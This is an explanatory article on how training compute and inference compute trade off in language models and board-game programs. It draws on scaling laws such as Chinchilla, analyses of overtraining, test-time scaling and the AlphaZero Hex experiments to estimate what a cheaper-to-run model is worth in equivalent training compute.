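# Converting cheaper AI inference into equivalent training compute

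## Training compute, inference compute and the conversion problem

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to train an AI system. Training happens once and sets the system's internal numbers. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run the system after training, and each question a user asks requires more of it. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

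Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. A game-playing program that searches through more moves can match an opponent that had more training but searches less, and a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can match a larger model that answers at once. Developers make the opposite trade when they train a small model for longer than usual so that it costs less to run. Researchers have measured these trades in several kinds of system, which raises the question of whether a fall in the cost of running AI can be restated as a gain in training compute, and if so at what rate.

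### What training and running a model cost

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its input. During pretraining, the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

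The standard cost estimates come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the token costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much work again. A training token therefore costs 6N, and for D training tokens:

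- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute ≈ 2N per token

The inference compute for a whole answer is 2N times the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer, so they can use far more compute per question than you would expect from their size.

The 2N figure leaves out most of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. They considered it small when a model's width (how many numbers represent each token) exceeded one twelfth of the text length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that compute approaches 2N for large models or short texts. For a text of one million tokens, the width would have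 to exceed 83,000. Large models are much narrower than that, so 2N understates the compute for long documents unless the developer has redesigned attention.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a convenient example because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the necessary figures. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. N is therefore the number of active parameters, 49 billion. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens.

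- Pretraining: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Running: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

The pretraining figure excludes the reinforcement learning that followed. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, so pretraining used about as much computation as ten billion such answers.

Running the model takes negligible compute for one user, but not for a company. Dividing pretraining compute (6ND) by inference compute per token (2N) gives 3D, so V4-Pro's inference compute matches its pretraining compute after 99 trillion tokens. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) considers a service with 300 million users who each send one query of 1,000 tokens a day. Such a service processes about 110 trillion tokens a year, so V4-Pro would reach 99 trillion in eleven months.

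Villalobos and Atkinson also offered a rule of thumb that inference on one token takes about the square root of the training compute. The rule fits GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. For V4-Pro, it overestimates the compute per token by a factor of 32. Mixture-of-experts designs and much larger training sets have reduced the compute per token relative to training compute, so the rule is not a reliable guide to current models.

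### Why progress estimates count in training compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, with 44 times less training compute. OpenAI, where both worked, compared the effect to inflation in reverse: a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, so comparing raw FLOP totals across years is misleading.

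Effective training compute accounts for algorithmic progress by multiplying physical training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Physical compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with some reason, since it applies a gain measured on one image task to all large AI experiments.

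The Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the same idea with a graph. Capability rises along a line as training compute grows, an innovation shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. The shift can vary with the amount of training compute, so a gain in effective compute holds at a particular scale. In one experiment it discusses, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

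For a single technique the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that would have matched the technique's effect on performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model that had training compute C, used as efficiently as possible, without the technique.
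2. Measure the performance with the technique, at the same C.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the improved performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model with five times the training, the gain is 5.

Training compute is used as the unit, even for techniques that often involve no training, because it allows progress on different tasks to be compared. Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress, and no natural scale connects them. But more training compute raises performance fairly predictably on a very wide range of tasks, so gains on both tests can be expressed in terms of it. The unit also suited the early studies. Hernandez and Brown chose it because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them.

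The unit does hide something. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 20 for Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, with no increase in inference cost. They estimated a gain of more than 26 for a method that generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and lets a second model pick the best, which made each answer 200 times as expensive. The two gains look alike until one reads the separate column for inference cost. (Both are lower bounds on particular benchmarks, drawn from other researchers' results.)

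Inference savings have been counted separately from training savings from the start. Hernandez and Brown noted that the inference compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, about the same pace as training compute, but they left that figure out of their effective-compute total. OpenAI considered such savings meaningful mostly for their economic consequences, and much less for future research. This was sensible for the image classifiers of 2020, which processed each image once and did not become more accurate when that step took less compute. A reasoning model, however, can use the saved compute to work on a problem for longer.

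### Cheaper answers and better answers

Terms like "progress in inference" can refer to either runtime savings or inference scaling. A runtime saving is the factor by which the inference compute or cost needed for the same performance falls. Inference scaling means using more inference compute on a task to get a better answer.

A runtime saving can pay for inference scaling. Suppose a company spends one dollar on each hard question and its model becomes ten times cheaper to run. The company can save ninety cents per question, or it can keep spending the dollar and have the model write ten times as many tokens or make ten attempts and choose among them. If the extra work improves the answers, the company gets more capability for the same money.

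With one million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, so the same computation covers about 3.7 times as many tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes further inference scaling more feasible.

Savings in real models seldom come alone, though. V4-Pro is also a better model than V3.2. DeepSeek's next release, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, shows how tangled the changes can be. In DeepSeek's own tests its base version is comparable to that of V4-Pro with about a quarter of the active parameters, which is a real runtime saving. But DeepSeek had also changed the architecture, improved the training data and used more of it. Applying 6ND and 2N to the published figures gives:

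| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion when writing, 8 billion when reading | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ writing, 1.6 × 10¹⁰ reading |

On these estimates, V4.1-Flash took less than half the pretraining compute of V4-Pro and also cost less to run. An analyst who credited it with a training gain and then added its runtime saving, converted into training compute, could easily count the same improvement twice. This is less of a problem for changes to a finished model, such as quantization, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision.

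### The equal-performance curve

The trade-off between training and inference compute can be shown on a graph, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis. Both axes are in orders of magnitude (OOM), so each step is a factor of ten. An equal-performance curve connects all the combinations of training and inference compute that reach a given test score. From the upper left of the curve to the lower right, systems have more training compute and use less inference compute per task. Higher scores have curves further up and to the right.

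V4-Flash and V4-Pro come close to being two points on one such curve. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, achieves results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. But V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as much compute per token, so V4-Flash uses more inference compute only if it writes more than 3.8 times as many tokens. If it writes fewer, it uses less compute for both training and inference, and there is no trade-off. V4-Flash still trails on tests of factual knowledge, so a curve for mathematics is a poor guide to one for recalling facts, and each task needs its own.

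The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate, or how many orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. Villalobos and Atkinson give an example from AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and filters them. A model with a tenth of the training compute (1 OOM less) needed about 32 times the inference compute (1.5 OOM more) to perform equally well, so the exchange rate was 1.5.

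Authors quote such trades in both directions, so the exchange rate here always has inference compute in the numerator. Villalobos and Atkinson also describe a language model that uses 2 OOM more training compute to save 1 OOM of inference compute, which is a rate of 0.5, not 2. The higher the rate, the worse inference compute is as a substitute for training compute.

The slope of a curve doesn't stay the same indefinitely. Far enough to the upper left, extra inference stops making up for missing training, and far enough to the lower right, extra training stops reducing the inference compute needed for an answer. The span is the range over which one kind of compute can still replace the other. Its limits are partly a matter of definition, and Villalobos and Atkinson set them where the trade becomes worse than 6 to 1. They expected most techniques to have a span of one or two orders of magnitude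 in each kind of compute. An exchange rate of 1.5 that holds over one order of magnitude therefore can't be assumed to hold for a thousandfold saving.

### Ten times cheaper to run, with the same training

Suppose a model comes to need only a tenth as much compute to run, while its training stays the same. Does this count as algorithmic progress, and if so, how much?

Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, a tenfold cut in inference cost has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, because the model performs as before and C′ equals C. That seems too strict for a model that could use the saving to reason for longer. Calling it a tenfold gain is no better justified, because running ten copies of a model for the price of one is not equivalent to running one model trained with ten times the compute.

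The equal-performance curve suggests a figure in between. A tenfold runtime saving moves the whole curve down by one OOM. The equivalent training gain is the distance that better training methods would have had to move the curve left for the same effect. At an exchange rate of 1.5, that distance is two thirds of an OOM, a factor of about 4.6; at a rate of 3, it is a third of an OOM, a factor of about 2.2. If the model is already at the end of its span, where more runtime compute no longer improves its answers, the saving is equivalent to no extra training compute, even if it saves a lot of money.

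Researchers who forecast AI-driven AI research ask whether AI systems doing the research could improve software fast enough to keep progress accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the usual model, in which the improvement can be measured by how efficiently an algorithm uses training compute. The estimated pace of progress depends on whether a tenfold runtime saving counts as a factor of 1, 4.6 or 10 in that measure. This choice also changes the estimate of the returns parameter, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort, and the forecast of acceleration depends on that parameter.

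## What scaling laws imply about smaller models trained for longer

Researchers use the term overtraining for training a small model longer so that it costs less to run, because this takes more training compute than a larger model would need to reach the same performance. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, estimate how much extra training is needed for a given saving in running costs.

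### The trade-off in the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable.
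- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

A, B, α and β are fitted positive numbers. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same team trained to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. With the same training compute budget, it clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

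The law becomes an equal-performance curve once compute replaces N and D. Write IC for inference compute per token and TC for training compute. IC is 2N, so N = IC/2. TC is 6ND, so D = TC/6N = TC/(3·IC). Substituting both gives:

L = E + A/(IC/2)^α + B/(TC/(3·IC))^β

Holding the loss L fixed gives a curve relating training compute to inference compute per token (IC). IC appears in both the size term and the data term, with opposite effects. A higher IC means a larger model, which lowers the size term. But with the same training compute, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens, which raises the data term.

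The coefficients Hoffmann's team published contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a figure in the paper. They found that the published values were rounded too coarsely and that the original fitting procedure had stopped before reaching the best fit. The published law implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected law gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as training compute grows because α and β are nearly equal.

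The corrected law is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so the total loss is about 1.97.

Suppose a developer starts from the compute-optimal model, the one that reaches its loss with the least training compute, and then shrinks it while keeping the loss the same. The corrected law gives the following:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Exchange rate at this point |
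|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1× | 20 | 1× | unlimited |
| 1/2 | 2.5× | 100 | 1.3× | 1.3 |
| 1/3 | 6.3× | 380 | 2.1× | 0.53 |
| 1/4 | 18× | 1,400 | 4.5× | 0.27 |
| 1/5 | 70× | 7,000 | 14× | 0.14 |
| 1/6 | 710× | 86,000 | 120× | 0.05 |

The exchange rate in the last column is βQ/(αP − βQ), where P is the size term and Q is the data term. The multiples in the table depend only on α and β, so they are the same for small and large models.

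Halving the model from its optimal size takes 26% more training compute, but going from a fifth to a sixth of the optimal size multiplies training compute by more than eight. As the model shrinks, the size term grows until it alone accounts for all the loss above E. The data term would then have to be zero, which would take infinitely many tokens. With the corrected coefficients, this happens at about 15% of the optimal size, where the curve on the graph becomes horizontal. No amount of data would let a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters match Chinchilla.

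At the other end, the curve is vertical at the compute-optimal model and then bends back. A model larger than this, trained with the same compute, is trained on less data, which raises the loss more than the extra size lowers it. Keeping performance constant then takes more training compute as well as more inference compute. Gopher was on this part of the curve, which is why Chinchilla could perform better with a quarter of the inference compute and no more training compute.

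This is also why the law offers no way to save training compute on a compute-optimal model. Such a model is already at the point on its curve with the least training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson drew this conclusion about the models of 2023, which developers were training with close to the minimum compute.

Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements and neither can fully replace the other. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate an elasticity of about 0.76 between parameters and data in the Chinchilla law. They then simplify the law so that parameters and data are only useful in a fixed proportion, which they consider a reasonable approximation. It may be reasonable for predicting total spending, but it removes any benefit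 from overtraining, because data beyond that proportion does not improve a model of a given size.

### How much inference a developer can save

With the published coefficients, Villalobos and Atkinson found that increasing training compute by about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) saves about 0.7 OOM of inference compute. This span ends at their limit of 6 to 1. The exchange rate over the span averages 0.58, so a tenfold increase in training compute replaces slightly less than a fourfold increase in inference compute.

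Repeating the calculation with the corrected coefficients gives 1.0 OOM of training for 0.6 OOM of inference, an average rate of 0.59. The error in the original fit therefore hardly changes the rate, but it does matter for larger savings. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of a model that uses 2 OOM more training compute to save 1 OOM of inference. This is impossible under the corrected law, because a compute-optimal model can't shrink by a factor of ten at equal loss.

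These figures assume that equal loss means equal performance. They also assume that both models write answers of the same length, because the law only covers compute per token, and that there is enough text to train on. Matching Chinchilla with a model a quarter of its size would take about 25 trillion tokens, which is within the range of current training sets. A model a fifth of its size would need about 100 trillion.

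Pruning also makes a model smaller, but it starts from a trained model. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, a developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of its weights (parameters) to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, a tenth of the weights remain. Each round takes less compute than the one before because the network is smaller, so the whole process takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

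At the largest scale tested, pruning saved about 1 OOM of inference compute for about 0.7 OOM more training compute, with no loss of performance. That is an exchange rate of 1.4 OOM of inference saved per OOM of extra training, far better than with overtraining. Larger networks could also have a larger share of their weights pruned.

Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect this result to carry over to harder tasks or to models that generate text. The data came from image classifiers, and they suspected that the largest of these were overfitting, meaning that they had more parameters than the task needed and had begun to memorise their training images. A network like that has many weights it does not need. They also doubted that the savings from pruning and overtraining would add up, since both save inference compute by reducing the number of parameters. In practice, setting a weight to zero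 also saves computation only if the hardware can skip it.

### Adding expected demand

The equal-performance curve shows which trades are possible, but not which one a developer should make. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, answer this by adding the tokens that a model will process over its lifetime, D_inf. They fix the loss and look for the model size and training tokens D that minimise total compute:

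6ND + 2N·D_inf

No general formula gives the answer, so they solve the problem numerically, but the equal-performance curve gives a simple rule for recognising it. Shrinking the model slightly saves some lifetime inference compute but requires more training compute. The developer should stop shrinking it when these two amounts are equal, which happens when the exchange rate equals training compute divided by lifetime inference compute. If a developer expects to use equal compute for training and inference, the rate should be 1, which under the corrected Chinchilla law means a model 45% of the optimal size. If inference will take six times as much compute as training, the rate should be 1/6, and the model should be about a fifth of the optimal size.

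In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data reduces the total compute for training and inference by 28%. When the target is the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expected demand is 100 billion tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, at 6 billion parameters.

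Costs in dollars push the optimum much further. Chips typically run at around half of their peak speed during training but can fall to about 1% when a model generates text, because it has to produce tokens one after another. A FLOP of inference is therefore more expensive than a FLOP of training. For the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and a demand of 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues' two calculations give:

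| What the developer minimises | Parameters | Training tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 41.6 billion | 7.9 trillion | 12% of FLOP |
| Total cost | 21.5 billion | 27 trillion | 54% of cost |

An exchange rate in FLOP is therefore a poor guide to an exchange rate in money. (These examples use the original coefficients with slightly less rounding, so the 70-billion-parameter baseline has about 61 tokens per parameter, not 20.)

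Hoffmann's team had mostly trained models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues tested whether the Chinchilla law holds beyond that. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and on up to 10,000 for the smallest size. Loss kept falling throughout. They took this as a lack of evidence for a critical model size, a limit that Harm de Vries had put at roughly 30% of the compute-optimal size. But the result doesn't rule out such a limit, because under the Chinchilla law a small model's loss keeps falling with more data yet never gets below E + A/N^α.

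They also found that a law fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimates the benefit of further data. Their own fits can be put through Villalobos and Atkinson's calculation, with the same 6-to-1 limits:

| Fit | α | β | Extra training | Inference saved | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 0.58 |
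| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.0 OOM | 0.6 OOM | 0.59 |
| Sardana and colleagues, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3.0 OOM | 1.8 OOM | 0.61 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.6 OOM | 1.0 OOM | 0.60 |

The average exchange rate is close to 0.6 in every row, even though the coefficients differ widely. The span is much less certain, since leaving out the heavily overtrained runs nearly doubles it, from 1.6 to 3.0 OOM of training compute. The law is therefore fairly informative about how much extra training compute a moderate inference saving requires, but unreliable about how large a saving is possible.

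*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) supports this caution. It fits the law to two selections of training runs on the same text. On one dataset, the coefficient A is 119 with one selection and 187,000 with the other. The exponents partly compensate for this, but anyone extrapolating to heavily overtrained models should check which tokens-per-parameter ratios the original runs covered.

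### Spending the saving on more attempts

Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each request once. A small model can also use its lower running cost to make several attempts at the same question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include this by adding a term for the number of attempts, k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is based on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, rather than on the prediction of ordinary text. L falls as pass@k rises. G and γ are again fitted numbers.

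Each attempt uses about 2N FLOP per token, so a budget of C_inf per token allows k = C_inf/(2N) attempts. Halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. Substituting for k turns the last term into K = G·(2N/C_inf)^γ, which increases with model size. In the original Chinchilla problem, the best model size for a fixed training budget satisfies αP = βQ, where P and Q are again the size and data terms. Adding K changes this condition to αP = βQ + γK, which moves the optimum towards smaller models trained on more data.

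The formula assumes that extra attempts reduce the loss by the same amount however good the model is, so Roberts and colleagues also built a second version that predicts pass@k directly. This version estimates how success rates vary across questions, and how that spread changes as the model improves, because the average success rate alone would be misleading. For example, if a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its success rate with two attempts is still 50%, but a calculation from the average would give 75%.

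Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from an earlier study and heavily overtrained the other 21 themselves. They tested the models on four existing benchmarks and four sets of synthetic questions, all simple enough for small models. When they fitted the laws to only the 85 standard models and predicted the performance of the overtrained ones, the loss version had an average error of 2.8% and the accuracy version 8.4%. Both somewhat overestimated performance.

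They then compared models that had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same inference budget, 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. This inference budget pays for about one attempt by the 901-million-parameter model and 27 by a model with 37 million parameters. The best overtrained model won on all eight tasks. Four of them show the range:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best standard model |
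|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

Across the eight tasks, the best model was between 4 and 24 times smaller than the standard one. At this training budget, a 37-million-parameter model is trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. When extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP, both versions of the law also imply that extreme overtraining is best for an inference budget equal to one pass through the original Chinchilla.

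The LAMBADA result is the most convincing because the standard model there was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. On five of the tasks, the standard model had 901 million parameters and was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, so part of the gap may come from an undertrained baseline. Scores near zero, as on ARC-Easy, are weak evidence in either direction.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after further training on three of the benchmarks, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one form of this training raised the best overtrained model to 66.8% and the best standard model to 57.6%. Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which is consistent with recommending less overtraining. That finding is also a reason to doubt that two models with equal pretraining loss are equally useful after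 fine-tuning.

Both budgets were fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't measure an exchange rate. It does show that runtime savings can be used to improve performance, as long as something can pick out a correct attempt. Pass@k assumes this selection is perfect and takes no compute, which is realistic for code with automatic tests but much less so for an essay. The largest model had under a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues list larger tests and more realistic inference costs as future work.

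### How far developers have gone

Developers now routinely overtrain their models. Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and its 2024 successor, Llama 3 8B, on almost 1,900. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the trend during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. For each model with known figures, he divided its actual size by the size that the Chinchilla law would recommend for its training compute. The ratio falls to about 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving roughly every 15 months. Since a smaller model can train on proportionally more tokens with the same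 compute, tokens per parameter roughly triple each year.

Some of this may reflect a shift to mixture-of-experts models, for which Ruiloba Portilla counted only the active parameters. This is the right number for inference cost, but the Chinchilla law comes from models that use all of their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 670 training tokens per active parameter, which would make it heavily overtrained, but only 21 per total parameter, which is almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal. As more developers adopt this design, the measured ratio falls even if nobody trains models for longer relative to their total size.

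To the extent that the trend is real overtraining, each further increase in tokens per parameter shrinks the model less. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 380 tokens per parameter makes a model a third smaller at equal loss but takes about 1.7 times the training compute. Going from 1,400 to 7,000 makes a model only a fifth smaller and takes about 3.2 times the training compute.

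Overtraining has also made it possible to save training compute by using a larger model, a trade that Villalobos and Atkinson ruled out in 2023. A developer with a model at a quarter of its optimal size could train one four times larger to the same loss with 4.5 times less compute. That saves 0.65 OOM of training compute and adds 0.6 OOM of inference compute per token, or about 0.9 OOM added for each OOM saved.

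## Experiments with board games

Overtraining saves inference compute by shrinking the model. A game-playing program can also vary its inference compute while keeping the same model, by examining more or fewer positions before each move. Researchers can set the number of positions and measure its effect by having programs play matches, which makes board games convenient for tracing equal-performance curves.

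### Tree search and Elo ratings

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns a two-player game by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, runs the network on that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each position examined is a node in the search tree. After a set number of nodes, the program normally plays the move that the search visited most often.

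Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the program generates training data by playing against itself with search switched on. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome come closer to the actual results. The next round of games starts from a better network, which also makes the searches better.

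The inference compute for a move is the number of nodes times the compute needed to run the network once. The same trained network can play with one node or with 100,000. Older programs relied far more on search. IBM's Deep Blue examined over 100 million chess positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

Elo ratings measure playing strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

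1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The system also assumes that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats B will also beat anyone B beats. Elo ratings would therefore be meaningless in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

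### The trade-off in Hex

The best-known measurement, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), uses the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder in small steps by enlarging it.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 to 9 cells a side. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the length of training varied. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models at intervals during training. Pairs of snapshots played 1,024 games each, about 700 million games in all. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the top of the rating scale at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

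Every model searched 64 nodes per move, both during training and in the main evaluation. Strength followed an S-curve as training compute grew. Play was random at first, then improved steeply, then levelled off near perfection. On the steep part of the curve, the best models gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games.

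Non-transitive ratings could have distorted this slope, so Jones also rated the snapshots by their results against a single top player. The resulting curves were noisier but had a similar shape, with a slope of about 600 Elo.

Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and let them search between 1 and 512 nodes per move to find the least training and test-time compute needed to reach a given rating. With both kinds of compute measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), these combinations lay along straight lines. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the exchange rate is about 1.18 OOM of test-time compute per OOM of training compute.

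The lines end at a search of one node, where the program plays the network's first choice. More training can still improve that choice, but no search is left to remove, so only a smaller network could reduce the compute per move. Going from 512 nodes to one saves 2.7 OOM of inference compute. If the rate of 1.18 held over that whole range, this saving would require 2.3 OOM more training compute, a factor of 200.

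### Why search can replace training

Jones expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one substituted for the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

The sizes of the two budgets fit this explanation well. A network that needs about 500,000 FLOP per position was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, and a 64-node search with it takes about 3.2 × 10⁷ FLOP. Training runs on that board used up to two billion positions. Running a 64-node search at each of them takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, close to Jones's limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per training run. Training takes about two billion times as much compute as choosing a move because it involves about two billion such choices.

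But this doesn't explain the exchange rate. Suppose that improving play everywhere takes K times as much compute as improving it in one position. Multiplying both budgets by ten leaves K unchanged, so K affects where the equal-performance curve lies on the graph but not how steep it is. The explanation is therefore as compatible with a rate of 0.5 or 3 as it is with 1.18.

Results from different board sizes are also ambiguous. Each increase in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, while the gain per OOM stayed the same. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also highlights this regularity. A larger board has many more positions for training to cover, as the explanation requires. But it is also harder to search, and Jones reported the trade-off only for the 9×9 board. A more direct test would be to train models on a narrow set of positions,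 such as those after a single opening, and check whether the curve moves towards less training compute without changing its slope.

A simpler reason to expect training compute to substitute for inference compute is that AlphaZero's network trains on the results of earlier searches. A well-trained network can therefore immediately identify moves that a weaker one would need to search many nodes to find. This doesn't predict a rate of 1.18 either, but it makes the result less surprising.

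### How the rate changes with playing strength

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments in 2023. They fitted this formula, in which C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes and each σ is a separate S-curve:

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

For a fixed network, the exchange rate between training and search is the slope of the training S-curve divided by the slope of the search S-curve. For example, if another OOM of training adds 300 Elo and another OOM of search adds 200, it takes 1.5 OOM more search to make up for 1 OOM less training. Since both slopes change along their curves, the exchange rate changes too.

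In weak play, slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute replaced 1 OOM of training compute. In strong play, 1.1 OOM of inference compute replaced 1.6 OOM of training compute, so inference compute was more effective per OOM. Bigger models alone could not reach perfect play, and above about −500 Elo the program needed more search nodes to keep improving.

The last column of this table applies each rate to a model that becomes ten times cheaper to run and uses the whole saving for more search:

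| Analysis | Training compute | Inference compute that replaces it | Exchange rate | Training gain equal to a tenfold runtime saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 9×9 board | 1 OOM | 1.18 OOM | 1.18 | 7× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, weak play | 1 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 | 4× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, strong play | 1.6 OOM | 1.1 OOM | 0.69 | 28× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, perfect play | none | none | undefined | undefined |

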